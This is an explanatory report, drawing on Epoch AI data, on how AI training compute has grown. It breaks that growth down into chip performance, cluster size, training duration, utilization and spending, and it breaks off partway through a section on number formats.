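# What drives the growth of AI training compute: chips, cluster size, duration, utilization and spending

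## What training compute is and how fast it has grown

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the largest models, it has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. The largest known training run of 2025 used more than a thousand times as much compute as the largest of 2020. Chips improved much more slowly than that, but developers also used more chips for each model, ran them for longer and spent far more money. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how much each of these contributed to the growth and how much further each can go.

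Training compute gets attention because using more of it has usually produced better models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains large public databases on AI models and chips, attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute, placing additional requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. More than 30 models had exceeded that threshold by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

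### Inside a training run

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. The computer takes a batch of examples (for a language model, text cut into short pieces called tokens), calculates the model's predictions, compares them with the actual text, and makes a small correction to every parameter. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Epoch AI uses Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, as the worked example in its model database documentation because Meta disclosed so much about it. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, which makes about half a million rounds of correction.

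The chips that do this are accelerators, processors specialized for large amounts of parallel arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known families. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a countertop microwave, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A single accelerator would be far too slow, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster, or tens or hundreds of thousands for the largest projects. They split the work among the chips, which exchange results over a fast network in every round. The chips constantly wait for one another, so the cluster is in effect one machine that repeats the same procedure continuously for weeks or months.

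Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip's peak performance is the most FLOP/s it can deliver according to its maker's specification. For the Nvidia A100, the chip Meta used for Llama 2, the peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. The peak depends on the format because using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but arithmetic faster. Epoch AI estimates that halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. The common formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

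Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 1,000 A100s for 1,728 hours, or 72 days. This is the training duration, the wall-clock time from start to end regardless of how many chips are running. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours gives chip-hours. The run used about 1.72 million chip-hours, which is equivalent to running one A100 for 196 years.

No cluster sustains its peak for long. Chips stand idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and only part of the theoretical maximum ends up in the model's own arithmetic. That part is the utilization, which the technical literature often abbreviates as MFU. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as the typical range for large runs, and its database has 42% for Llama 2 70B. These figures are enough to recover the total:

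1.72 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 0.42 ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Training compute can also be estimated without using hardware data. For each token, training a language model takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. Multiplying six operations by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³. The hardware method, with an assumed utilization of 40%, gives 7.7 × 10²³, so the two agree to within about a tenth. This agreement is better evidence for the total than for the utilization. The database's utilization figure of 42% matches, to seven decimal places, the compute estimate of 8.1 × 10²³ divided by the hardware's theoretical maximum. Someone evidently calculated the utilization from that estimate, so it can't serve as an independent check.

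Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines the usual measure of training compute as the number of operations needed to train the final version of a system. This excludes abandoned attempts, preliminary experiments and inference, which means running the finished model for users. Epoch AI also counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. An operation on 8-bit numbers is less precise and takes fewer resources than one on 32-bit numbers, so part of the growth in FLOP comes from a shift to lower-precision operations.

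### The measured growth

In May 2024 Epoch AI published a detailed analysis of the trend that sorts models into overlapping groups. Notable models have more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result on a recognized benchmark, historical importance or significant use. Frontier models ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The compute needed to qualify as a frontier model therefore rises as models grow, and a model that qualified easily in 2018 would fall far short today.

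| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| Frontier models, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x–4.1x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
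| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |

The 4.2x figure is the most relevant to training modern frontier models. It is lower than the 5.3x for the whole period because frontier growth slowed at some point between late 2016 and mid-2019. Epoch AI suggests an explanation, though it says it isn't confident in it. Before the slowdown, researchers had been running experiments that were small relative to the hardware they could get, so once they saw the benefits of scale, they could expand quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to arrive. The 4.2x estimate is also sensitive to modelling choices. If the fitted line is allowed to jump as well as bend, recent growth comes out at 4.8x.

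The 3.3x figure deserves little weight. DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used most of their compute to simulate games. In the 2024 data, they used far more compute than other systems of their time, which made later growth look slower. But a later list from Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a tenth of what Google's translation system GNMT had used a year earlier. Whatever the reason for the change, AlphaGo Zero is not an outlier by that estimate.

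Training compute for language models grew as fast as 9.5x a year because they started far below the frontier and were catching up. They reached it around mid-2020, close to the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, and their growth then slowed to about the pace of other frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 is a decent test of the headline range of 4x to 5x a year. At 4x a year, the largest model should have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and at 5x a year, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

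The more widely cited figure is now 5x a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. It appears in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a less rounded 4.8x, with an interval of 4.1x to 5.6x, based on 42 models. Its sample differs from the one behind the 4.2x figure because it starts in 2020 instead of 2018, takes the five largest models at each release instead of the ten largest, and includes only language models.

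The restriction to language models probably matters most. In late 2019 some of the largest runs on record belonged to game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaStar, and a trend line through all kinds of models starts higher and climbs less steeply than one through language models alone. The number of models included seems to matter less, since Epoch AI varied it from 1 to 20 and found fairly stable growth rates. When Epoch AI later split the growth into its causes, using the top ten since 2018, the total again came to 4.2x a year. Single record-holders show the same rate, with estimated compute rising about 1,600-fold in the 5.1 years from GPT-3 in May 2020 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025.

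So the two figures don't conflict, and their intervals overlap. But they aren't interchangeable, because small differences compound. Six years of growth at 4.2x a year make a 5,500-fold increase, and six years at 5x make a 15,600-fold increase. For notable models as a whole, Epoch AI's later update is slightly above the 2024 estimate, at 4.4x a year in its summary and 4.7x in its regression table. Epoch AI doesn't explain the discrepancy. These results aren't independent confirmations, since they all come from one organization's database. An outside analysis by Lohn in 2023 also found that frontier growth slowed after about 2017, but it used the same data.

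### Why growth rates multiply

Training compute is the product of several quantities, so their growth factors multiply. If a developer doubles the number of chips in a year and also trains for 50% longer, compute rises 2 × 1.5 = 3 times. Adding the percentages (100% more chips, 50% more time) would give only 2.5 times, because it omits the work the additional chips do in the additional time.

It is less obvious how to say what fraction of the tripling came from the chips. The standard answer uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

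log 2 + log 1.5 = 0.301 + 0.176 = 0.477 = log 3

By this method, chips contributed 0.301 / 0.477, or 63%, of the growth, and duration contributed the other 37%. These are log shares, the kind Epoch AI computes. If growth is steady, the shares are the same over any period. After five years, the developer has 32 times as many chips, trains for 7.6 times as long and uses 243 times as much compute, and the split is still 63 to 37.

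A factor's log share is its portion of the growth rate, not the fraction of compute that would be lost without it. Added chips have a log share of 63%, but if the developer had never added a chip, compute would have grown 7.6-fold over the five years instead of 243-fold, leaving it 97% lower. Log shares also don't show what a developer short of chips would have done instead.

### The coverage of the data

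Epoch AI's database lists training compute for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, the number of chips for 860, training time for 558 and utilization for only 63. The overall growth rate is therefore much better supported by data than any breakdown of it into causes.

Many of the compute figures are estimates reconstructed from limited information. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI disclosed only that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit number format and 30% utilization, and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI may use a model's benchmark scores to estimate how much compute would normally be needed to reach them. It considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30.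 Its GPT-4 estimate is classed as speculative because it depends on secondhand reports.

Random errors of that size have a limited effect on a trend that spans several orders of magnitude and dozens of models. A shared bias would distort it more. If every estimate at the recent end of a six-year trend were three times too high, measured growth of 5x a year would correspond to true growth of 4.2x, because the error would inflate the annual rate by a factor of 1.2, the sixth root of 3. Such a bias could most easily arise in estimates for recent frontier models, because most are closed and developers disclose least about closed models.

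No public estimate of training compute seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. The latest models in Epoch AI's list are from September 2025, and an Epoch AI page that links to polling from July 2026 still gives Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. New flagship models aren't necessarily bigger than the last. GPT-5 used less compute in pretraining, the long first phase of training, than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. More recent evidence is indirect and comes from chip sales, data centers and company accounts. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. According to research collected in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site is doubling every seven months and Anthropic's spending on compute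 is rising 4x a year. None of these figures measures a training run, and company totals combine training with research and inference. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their largest runs could grow faster than the global supply of chips for some time.

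## The accounting identities and the shares they give

Epoch AI explains compute growth in two ways on the same web page. It attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending, and it also says that larger clusters have probably been the biggest driver at the frontier since 2018, with longer runs and better chips also important. The two explanations are compatible, but their causes don't belong in a single list because each explanation divides the same total growth differently. Simple arithmetic converts one breakdown into the other.

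### The physical identity

The first split uses four physical quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × duration in seconds

Take a run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is about the 16-bit peak of an Nvidia H100. If the chips achieve 40% utilization for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

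The European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as one of two ways to check whether a model passes the compute thresholds in the AI Act. If a cluster mixes chip types, the developer uses a weighted average of their peak performance. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. For example, a run that uses 5,000 chips for 50 days and then 10,000 for another 50 uses 750,000 chip-days. Multiplying the final cluster size by the full 100 days would overstate the total by a third.

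Training compute can be calculated from chip-hours without knowing the number of chips or the length of the run. In one worked example, the European Commission multiplies 370,000 hours of H100 use by a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed 50% utilization to get about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. But chip-hours alone aren't enough to tell whether a developer used many chips briefly or a few chips for a long time, so a model for which only chip-hours are known helps to measure total growth but not the shares due to cluster size and duration.

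The identity always holds because utilization is defined as the ratio that makes it hold. Any error in the other factors therefore makes the calculated utilization wrong. Suppose the developer in the first example announces a 10,000-chip cluster but trains on only 8,000 of the chips. Someone who calculates utilization from the true total compute and the announced cluster size will get 32% instead of 40%.

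### The economic identity

The second split has only two factors:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the example run uses 10,000 × 2,400 = 24 million chip-hours and costs $48 million. Each chip-hour yields 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying that by $48 million gives 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP again, as it must. The reason is easier to see with both factors written out:

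dollars spent = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s per chip × 3,600 × utilization ÷ price per chip-hour

The price multiplies the first line and divides the second, so it cancels when the two are multiplied. This leaves the physical identity, with cluster size and duration included in the dollars spent, and chip performance and utilization included in the FLOP per dollar. If the price rose to $3, the same run would cost $72 million and a dollar would buy only 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the compute wouldn't change.

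Spending is therefore not a fifth factor alongside the four physical ones. A developer that doubles its chips at a constant price doubles both its spending and its compute, but counting the chips and the spending as separate factors would give four times the compute. At the frontier, growth in chip performance, chip numbers and duration has multiplied to about 3.65x a year. Multiplying this by spending growth of 2.4x would give 8.8x, about twice the actual growth.

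All this assumes that the run pays only for the hours it uses. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put the cost of GPT-4's training at $40 million on that basis, with energy included, but estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The purchase price of a cluster is the same whether it trains for a month or a year. Anyone who uses acquisition cost for the dollars must therefore keep duration as a separate factor:

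training compute = acquisition cost × peak FLOP/s per dollar of hardware × utilization × duration in seconds

Both versions are valid. Trouble starts when someone takes cost growth from one and the remaining factors from the other.

### Epoch AI's breakdown since 2018

The main published estimate of the physical factors is Epoch AI's *Training compute growth is driven by larger clusters, longer training, and better hardware*. The analysis is undated, but a summary of it was online by 18 September 2025. It refers back to a growth rate of 4x to 5x a year since 2018, which matches results that Epoch AI published in May 2024. It was probably written between those dates, so it doesn't cover the models of 2026.

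Epoch AI started with the frontier models in its database, then removed those published before 2018 and those made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model, which left 63. Many of these lack some hardware details, so each factor has its own smaller sample. For chip performance and the number of chips, Epoch AI also dropped two models that used more than one type of chip.

Developers often don't report which number format they used. Where the format was known, Epoch AI used the chip's peak speed in that format. Otherwise it assumed 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, the parts of newer chips that specialize in multiplying matrices. For chips without tensor cores, it assumed ordinary 16-bit arithmetic if the model came out after 22 June 2017 and the chip ran faster in that format, and 32-bit arithmetic otherwise. These defaults are sensible but can miss recent progress. If a developer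 trained in 8-bit arithmetic and didn't disclose it, Epoch AI would use about half of the chips' relevant peak.

For each factor, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the values over time. The line's slope gives a constant yearly multiplier. To see how much the results depended on particular models, it redrew the sample at random 500 times, with some models repeated and others left out, and refitted the lines each time (bootstrapping). The log shares in the last column are calculated from the medians.

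| Quantity | 10th percentile | Median growth per year | 90th percentile | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.36x | 1.41x | 1.48x | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.50x | 1.69x | 1.91x | 41% |
| Training duration | 1.37x | 1.53x | 1.71x | 33% |
| Product of the three, where all are known | 3.58x | 4.27x | 4.93x | |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 3.74x | 4.17x | 4.62x | |

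The calculation behind the shares is short:

log 1.41 + log 1.69 + log 1.53 = 0.149 + 0.228 + 0.185 = 0.562

Dividing each term by 0.562 gives 27%, 41% and 33%, which add up to 101% because of rounding. Epoch AI calculated the shares separately in each of its 500 samples, and its median share for the number of chips is 40%, close to the 41% here.

The ranking of chip numbers above duration is uncertain because their ranges are wide and overlap, with duration's 90th percentile slightly above the median for chip numbers. Epoch AI therefore says only that larger clusters were "likely" the most significant driver. The range for chip performance is narrow, probably because frontier developers choose from the same few chips. We can be much more confident that chip numbers and duration together outweighed chip performance, because even their 10th-percentile growth rates multiply to 2.1x a year,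 well above the 1.48x at the top of the range for chip performance.

### Why the slopes multiply to only 3.65x

Multiplying the three medians gives 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 = 3.65x a year, less than the 4.17x for compute itself. Over seven years the difference would grow to a factor of about 2.6.

Missing data is the main reason. If all three fits used the same models, the logarithmic slopes would add up exactly, and the product of the separate growth rates would equal the growth rate of the product. But one developer discloses its chips and not its training time, another does the opposite, and the three lines end up describing different groups of models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three values and multiplied them before fitting, growth came out at 4.27x. (Medians from resampled data don't have to multiply exactly either, though that effect should be small.)

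By the same logic, at least one factor must have grown faster among the fully documented models than in its own larger sample. Epoch AI doesn't give separate slopes for that group, so it isn't clear which one. The split of 27, 41 and 33 could be somewhat different for those models.

Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the growth of the combined product and that of directly estimated compute. The 90% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 0.7. This is limited confirmation because the interval is wide and Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its chips and training time, following the same rules on number formats. For those models, the two figures are bound to move together.

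Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 of the models. It found a slight upward trend of 1.1x a year (90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x) and left this out of its main results. As a fourth factor, utilization would account for 7% of the growth. Multiplying 3.65x by 1.1 gives 4.0x, which closes most of the gap. But the combined product reaches 4.27x without utilization, so the gap is not evidence that utilization rose.

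### How much the shares move

Epoch AI repeated the analysis for models that were among the five largest when released, and again for those among the fifteen largest. No slope or share changed by a statistically significant amount. The largest difference was in the top five, where the share of compute growth attributed to the number of chips rose from 40% to 48%. This could be noise from a smaller sample, or the very largest projects may have relied more on big clusters.

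Changing the first year to 2017 or 2019 made little difference, except that chip performance grew about 1.6x a year instead of 1.4x when the trend started in 2017. If the other two slopes stayed the same, its share would rise from 27% to 33%. The switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic probably explains the faster growth, because a trend that begins in 2017 includes more of the resulting jump in performance. Nvidia's V100 came out in mid-2017, around when software also made 16-bit training possible on the older P100.

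A smooth curve also fits chip performance worse than it fits the other factors, because chip performance rises in steps when developers move to a new generation. Epoch AI tried a stepped curve, and its growth from first to last point wasn't significantly different from the slope of the smooth curve (p = 0.79). The steps therefore don't seem to bias the average, but 1.41x a year is still a poor estimate of growth in any single year.

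Restricting the sample to language models may matter more than any of these changes. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4x a year for language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest at the time. Compute for such models has grown 5x a year, so duration's log share is log 1.4 / log 5, or 21%. The same calculation, also using directly estimated compute, gives 30% for the frontier sample since 2018. "About a third" is a fair summary of duration's share in that sample, but it is probably too high for large language models since 2020.

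A comparison of single runs also shows a larger increase in chip numbers than in duration. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* names larger clusters as the main source of compute growth. It compares the original Transformer of 2017, which trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 GPUs, about 2,000 times as many. Training runs rarely exceed six months, and even a six-month run would be only about 365 times as long as the Transformer's. That increase is possible only because the Transformer's run was so short, and a run that already takes months could not be lengthened by the same factor.

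### From chip-hours to dollars

Chip-hours are the number of chips times the duration of training, and they grew 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.6x a year. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier training runs, including energy, grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Since cost is chip-hours times the price of a chip-hour, these rates imply that the price fell by 7% a year, but the uncertainty is large enough that it could have been rising. Over the same period, the peak performance of each chip grew 1.41x a year. Developers apparently paid about the same for an hour on a new chip as for an hour on its predecessors, and got much more computation.

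Epoch AI's two explanations fit together because growth in chip-hours and growth in spending are mostly the same growth measured in different units. In log terms, chip-hours account for 67% of the 4.17x annual growth in compute, and spending, which grows 2.4x a year, accounts for 61%.

Price-performance, the other term in the economic identity, is harder to estimate. Cottier and colleagues use a trend of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.38x, and Epoch AI uses a similar 1.35x. These rates account for 23% and 21% of compute growth, respectively. Adding spending brings the total to 82 to 84%. The rest corresponds to a multiplier of 1.26x to 1.29x a year, which the spending and price-performance trends don't capture.

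The shift to lower-precision number formats could explain much of the gap. Cottier and colleagues note that their price-performance trend compares chips at 32-bit precision and would be faster if it included shifts to lower precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit performance and includes a similar caution. Frontier training has long used 16 bits or fewer. In a separate analysis of electric power, Epoch AI credits lower-precision formats with an 8x improvement over ten years, or 1.23x a year, which is nearly enough to close the gap alone. Much of that gain probably came around 2017, though, because starting the physical breakdown in 2018 instead of 2017 noticeably lowers the growth in chip performance. The contribution since 2018 is likely smaller.

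Rising utilization is a second possible explanation for the gap, because price-performance is based on a chip's peak performance and a training run gets only part of that. If utilization rose 1.1x a year, it would explain about two-fifths of the gap. The evidence for the rise is weak, because the lower end of the estimate's interval is no growth.

The physical growth rates allow a rough estimate of how the gap divides. Chip performance in the formats developers used grew 1.41x a year, while the implied price of a chip-hour fell about 7% a year (a factor of 0.93). Peak FLOP per dollar therefore grew about 1.52x a year, compared with 1.38x at 32 bits. Formats could explain this difference, a factor of 1.10. Utilization might add another factor of 1.10, bringing the total to 1.21 of the missing 1.26. These rates all come from different sets of models, so the match is closer than the data justify.

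Differences between the samples could account for the whole gap. The cost study covers 41 models published from October 2015 to the end of 2023, while the physical breakdown starts in 2018 and may run into 2025. The choice of cost series matters at least as much. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. Excluding the models trained on TPUs raises estimated cost growth to about 3x a year.

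| Cost series | Cost growth | Price-performance growth | Product | Compute growth | Factor left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost, all chips | 2.4x | 1.38x | 3.3x | 4.17x | 1.26 |
| Cloud rental prices | 2.5x | 1.38x | 3.5x | 4.17x | 1.21 |
| Amortized cost, no TPUs | 3.0x | 1.38x | 4.1x | 4.17x | 1.01 |
| Epoch AI's dashboard | 3.5x | 1.49x | 5.2x | 5x | 0.96 |

The third row leaves almost no residual, but the match is inconclusive because it compares the costs of 22 models trained without TPUs with compute growth in a sample that includes TPU models. A product based on 32-bit price-performance also shouldn't match compute growth if number formats improved at all.

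The dashboard row is the newest test and leaves no gap, but it also combines trends from different periods. The compute trend begins in 2020, and the price-performance trend begins in 2023. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of the training runs behind the 5x trend came too early to benefit from that improvement.

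Dividing a model's training compute by its cost gives the compute per dollar, though only a few estimates are available here. Epoch AI lists GNMT, from September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and $200,000, or 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. The estimates for GPT-4, from March 2023, are 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $40 million, or 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. That is an improvement of 1.5x a year, faster than the 32-bit trend. Google's Gemini Ultra followed nine months later, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $30 million. That is 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, more than three times GPT-4's figure, and it raises the improvement since GNMT to 1.7x a year.

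Dividing compute growth of 4.17x by cost growth of 2.4x gives 1.74x, so these pairs suggest the unexplained part is at least partly real. But the estimates are rough, and nine months of technical progress can't explain the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Gemini Ultra ran on TPUs, and Cottier and colleagues estimated their cost as between the expense of making them and the price of a comparable GPU. By contrast, OpenAI's hardware cost includes the chip seller's full markup. FLOP per dollar therefore depends partly on who made the chips, as well as how good they are.

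### Spending growth by division

Some papers calculate spending growth from the identity instead of measuring costs. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which compares large developers with ones on a fixed budget, divides compute growth of 5x a year by hardware improvement of 1.4x and gets investment growth of 3.57x. This method counts as spending growth any compute growth that the hardware figure leaves out, including gains from number formats and utilization. From the same starting level, spending that grew 3.57x a year would after five years be more than seven times as high as spending that grew at the measured 2.4x.

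The result also depends heavily on the inputs. *Meek Models* attributes its 5x to a 2022 study of models from 2010 to 2022, but Epoch AI says its 2022 work found about 4x. With 4x, the same division gives 2.9x. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) takes 5x for compute and 1.37x for hardware efficiency from Epoch AI's dashboard, which would imply spending growth of 3.6x. With the dashboard's current 1.49x for performance per dollar, it would be 3.4x. None of these figures can be used to check the economic identity, because a growth rate calculated by division always satisfies it.

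### Shares and causes

Log shares don't show what made compute grow, and they depend partly on conventions. If a manufacturer starts selling two chips packaged together as a single accelerator, the number of chips in a cluster halves and the performance of each doubles. The training run is the same, but part of the growth has moved from one row of the table to another.

The factors also affect one another. A larger cluster spends more time exchanging results, which can lower utilization. Developers can substitute one factor for another. Epoch AI expects that economic limits may soon stop runs from getting longer, but notes that developers could use more chips instead. If they added enough chips to make up the difference, compute would keep growing at the old rate even though run length, with a share of about a third, had stopped contributing.

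There is some evidence that money is the underlying cause, since Epoch AI links the larger clusters and longer runs to AI budgets that have been growing 2x to 3x a year. But better chips can also increase spending. Chip performance growing 1.41x a year makes each chip-hour 7.9 times as productive after six years, so without that progress a developer would have needed 7.9 times as many chip-hours for the same run. Some developers might have paid for them, in which case better chips mainly saved money. Others might have decided that the project wasn't worth it, in which case better chips were also responsible for much of the spending. The log shares are the same in both cases, so telling them apart would take other evidence, such as how developers changed their plans when chips suddenly became scarce or expensive.

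## Performance and price of each chip

Peak chip performance is the easiest of the four physical factors to track because manufacturers publish it. The peak performance of chips used in frontier training runs has grown about 1.41x a year since 2018. Among Nvidia's data-center chips, performance per dollar has grown more slowly than performance per chip, because newer generations cost more. Peak performance also overstates progress because the memory and links that supply a chip with data have generally improved more slowly than its arithmetic speed.

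### What makes a chip faster

A chip does arithmetic with transistors, which are microscopic switches. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the number of transistors on AI chips doubled every 2.9 years, or 1.27x a year. Clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, didn't change significantly, so newer chips are faster mainly because they do more operations in each step. Even without specialized units, peak FP32 performance doubled every 2.3 years, faster than the transistor count, so designers also got somewhat more arithmetic out of each transistor.

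A much larger jump came from tensor cores, which are units built only to multiply and add matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and a GPU's general-purpose core does one multiplication and one addition at a time. Nvidia introduced tensor cores with the V100 in 2017. Each one could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third in a single step, a calculation that takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

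Epoch AI lists the V100's general-purpose cores at 16 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and 31 trillion in FP16, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. The chip's tensor cores reach 120 trillion in FP16, almost four times the general-purpose FP16 speed. On the H100, the same three figures are 67, 130 and 990 trillion, so the tensor cores are more than seven times as fast.

Part of the growth in AI performance comes from reducing performance in other kinds of computing, because specialized units take up chip area that other circuits could have used. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the move from GB200 to GB300 raised dense FP4 performance by half but cut FP64 performance, which scientific simulations need, from 2,880 trillion FLOP/s to 100 trillion.

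The last way to make a chip faster is to use more silicon. Lithography machines can print a single piece, or die, of at most 858 square millimeters, and large AI chips have reached that limit. With its Blackwell generation in 2024, Nvidia began to join two dies in one package with a very fast connection and sell them as one GPU. The Blackwell-based B200 has 2.2 times the peak 16-bit performance of the H100, but only 1.1 times as much per die. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors on two dies, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a product page from the cloud provider CUDO Compute. That is 4.2 times as many as the H100 has, and about half of the increase, in log terms, comes from the second die.

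### Peak performance by generation

Published peak speeds are easy to misread. Since the A100, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip some multiplications by zero, which doubles the theoretical peak if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Nvidia often quotes this "sparse" peak, but most calculations don't fit the pattern, so the "dense" peak, which assumes no skipping, is the better guide to training. For example, Nvidia lists the GB200 "superchip" at 10,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. That figure assumes sparsity and covers two GPUs, so each GPU's dense peak is 2,500 trillion FLOP/s.

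The figures below are all dense and in trillions of FLOP/s. Most of the 16-bit peaks come from Epoch AI. For shorter formats, the B200 figures come from Exxact, a server vendor; the GB200 figures from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm; and the Rubin figures from Nvidia's specifications as reproduced by Wccftech, a hardware news site. A dash means the chip has no hardware for that format.

| Nvidia chip | Release | FP16 or BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
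|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 120 | – | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,980 | – |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,200 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

| Google TPU | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5p | v6e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
| BF16 | 45 | 120 | 280 | 460 | 920 |

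From mid-2017 to mid-2024, peak 16-bit performance rose about 21-fold from Nvidia's V100 to its GB200 and about 20-fold from the TPU v2 to the TPU v6e. Both increases work out to 1.54x a year. The TPU v3 and v4 came close to the Nvidia chips of their time in performance per chip, but the other three TPUs had less than half the peak performance of their Nvidia contemporaries.

Published trends range more widely than this. Robi Rahman of Epoch AI found in 2024 that 16-bit performance grew 1.36x a year across AI hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues got 1.62x a year for 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They attribute the difference partly to Epoch AI's inclusion of many rarely used chips and partly to its separate trend lines for general-purpose and tensor cores. Their trend combines both types of core and uses FP32 speeds for GPUs made before Nvidia supported FP16 in hardware.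 It therefore describes well what buyers of Nvidia chips got, but it is a poor basis for extrapolation because it includes the one-time jumps to 16 bits and to tensor cores.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found a similar rate in the fastest clusters, with 16-bit performance per chip in the ten leading systems growing 1.6x a year between 2019 and early 2025. They think this exceeded the general trend because such systems use leading rather than average chips. The rate is also above the 1.41x for frontier training runs, but it's hard to say how much of that gap is real, because the two samples cover different years and Pilz and colleagues had little data on TPUs.

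"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a much higher rate. One version claims a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity on a Blackwell GPU in 2024. The shorter format accounts for a factor of 4 and sparsity for a factor of 2. In dense 16-bit arithmetic the gain is about 130-fold, or 1.84x a year instead of 2.4x. A factor of 6.3 of that came with the V100 in little more than a year, largely because of its tensor cores. The remaining 21-fold gain corresponds to the 1.54x a year already calculated.

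### What number formats contribute

The change from the A100 to the H100 is a simple case. A developer that trained in BF16 on A100s and switched to FP8 on H100s would have seen two gains:

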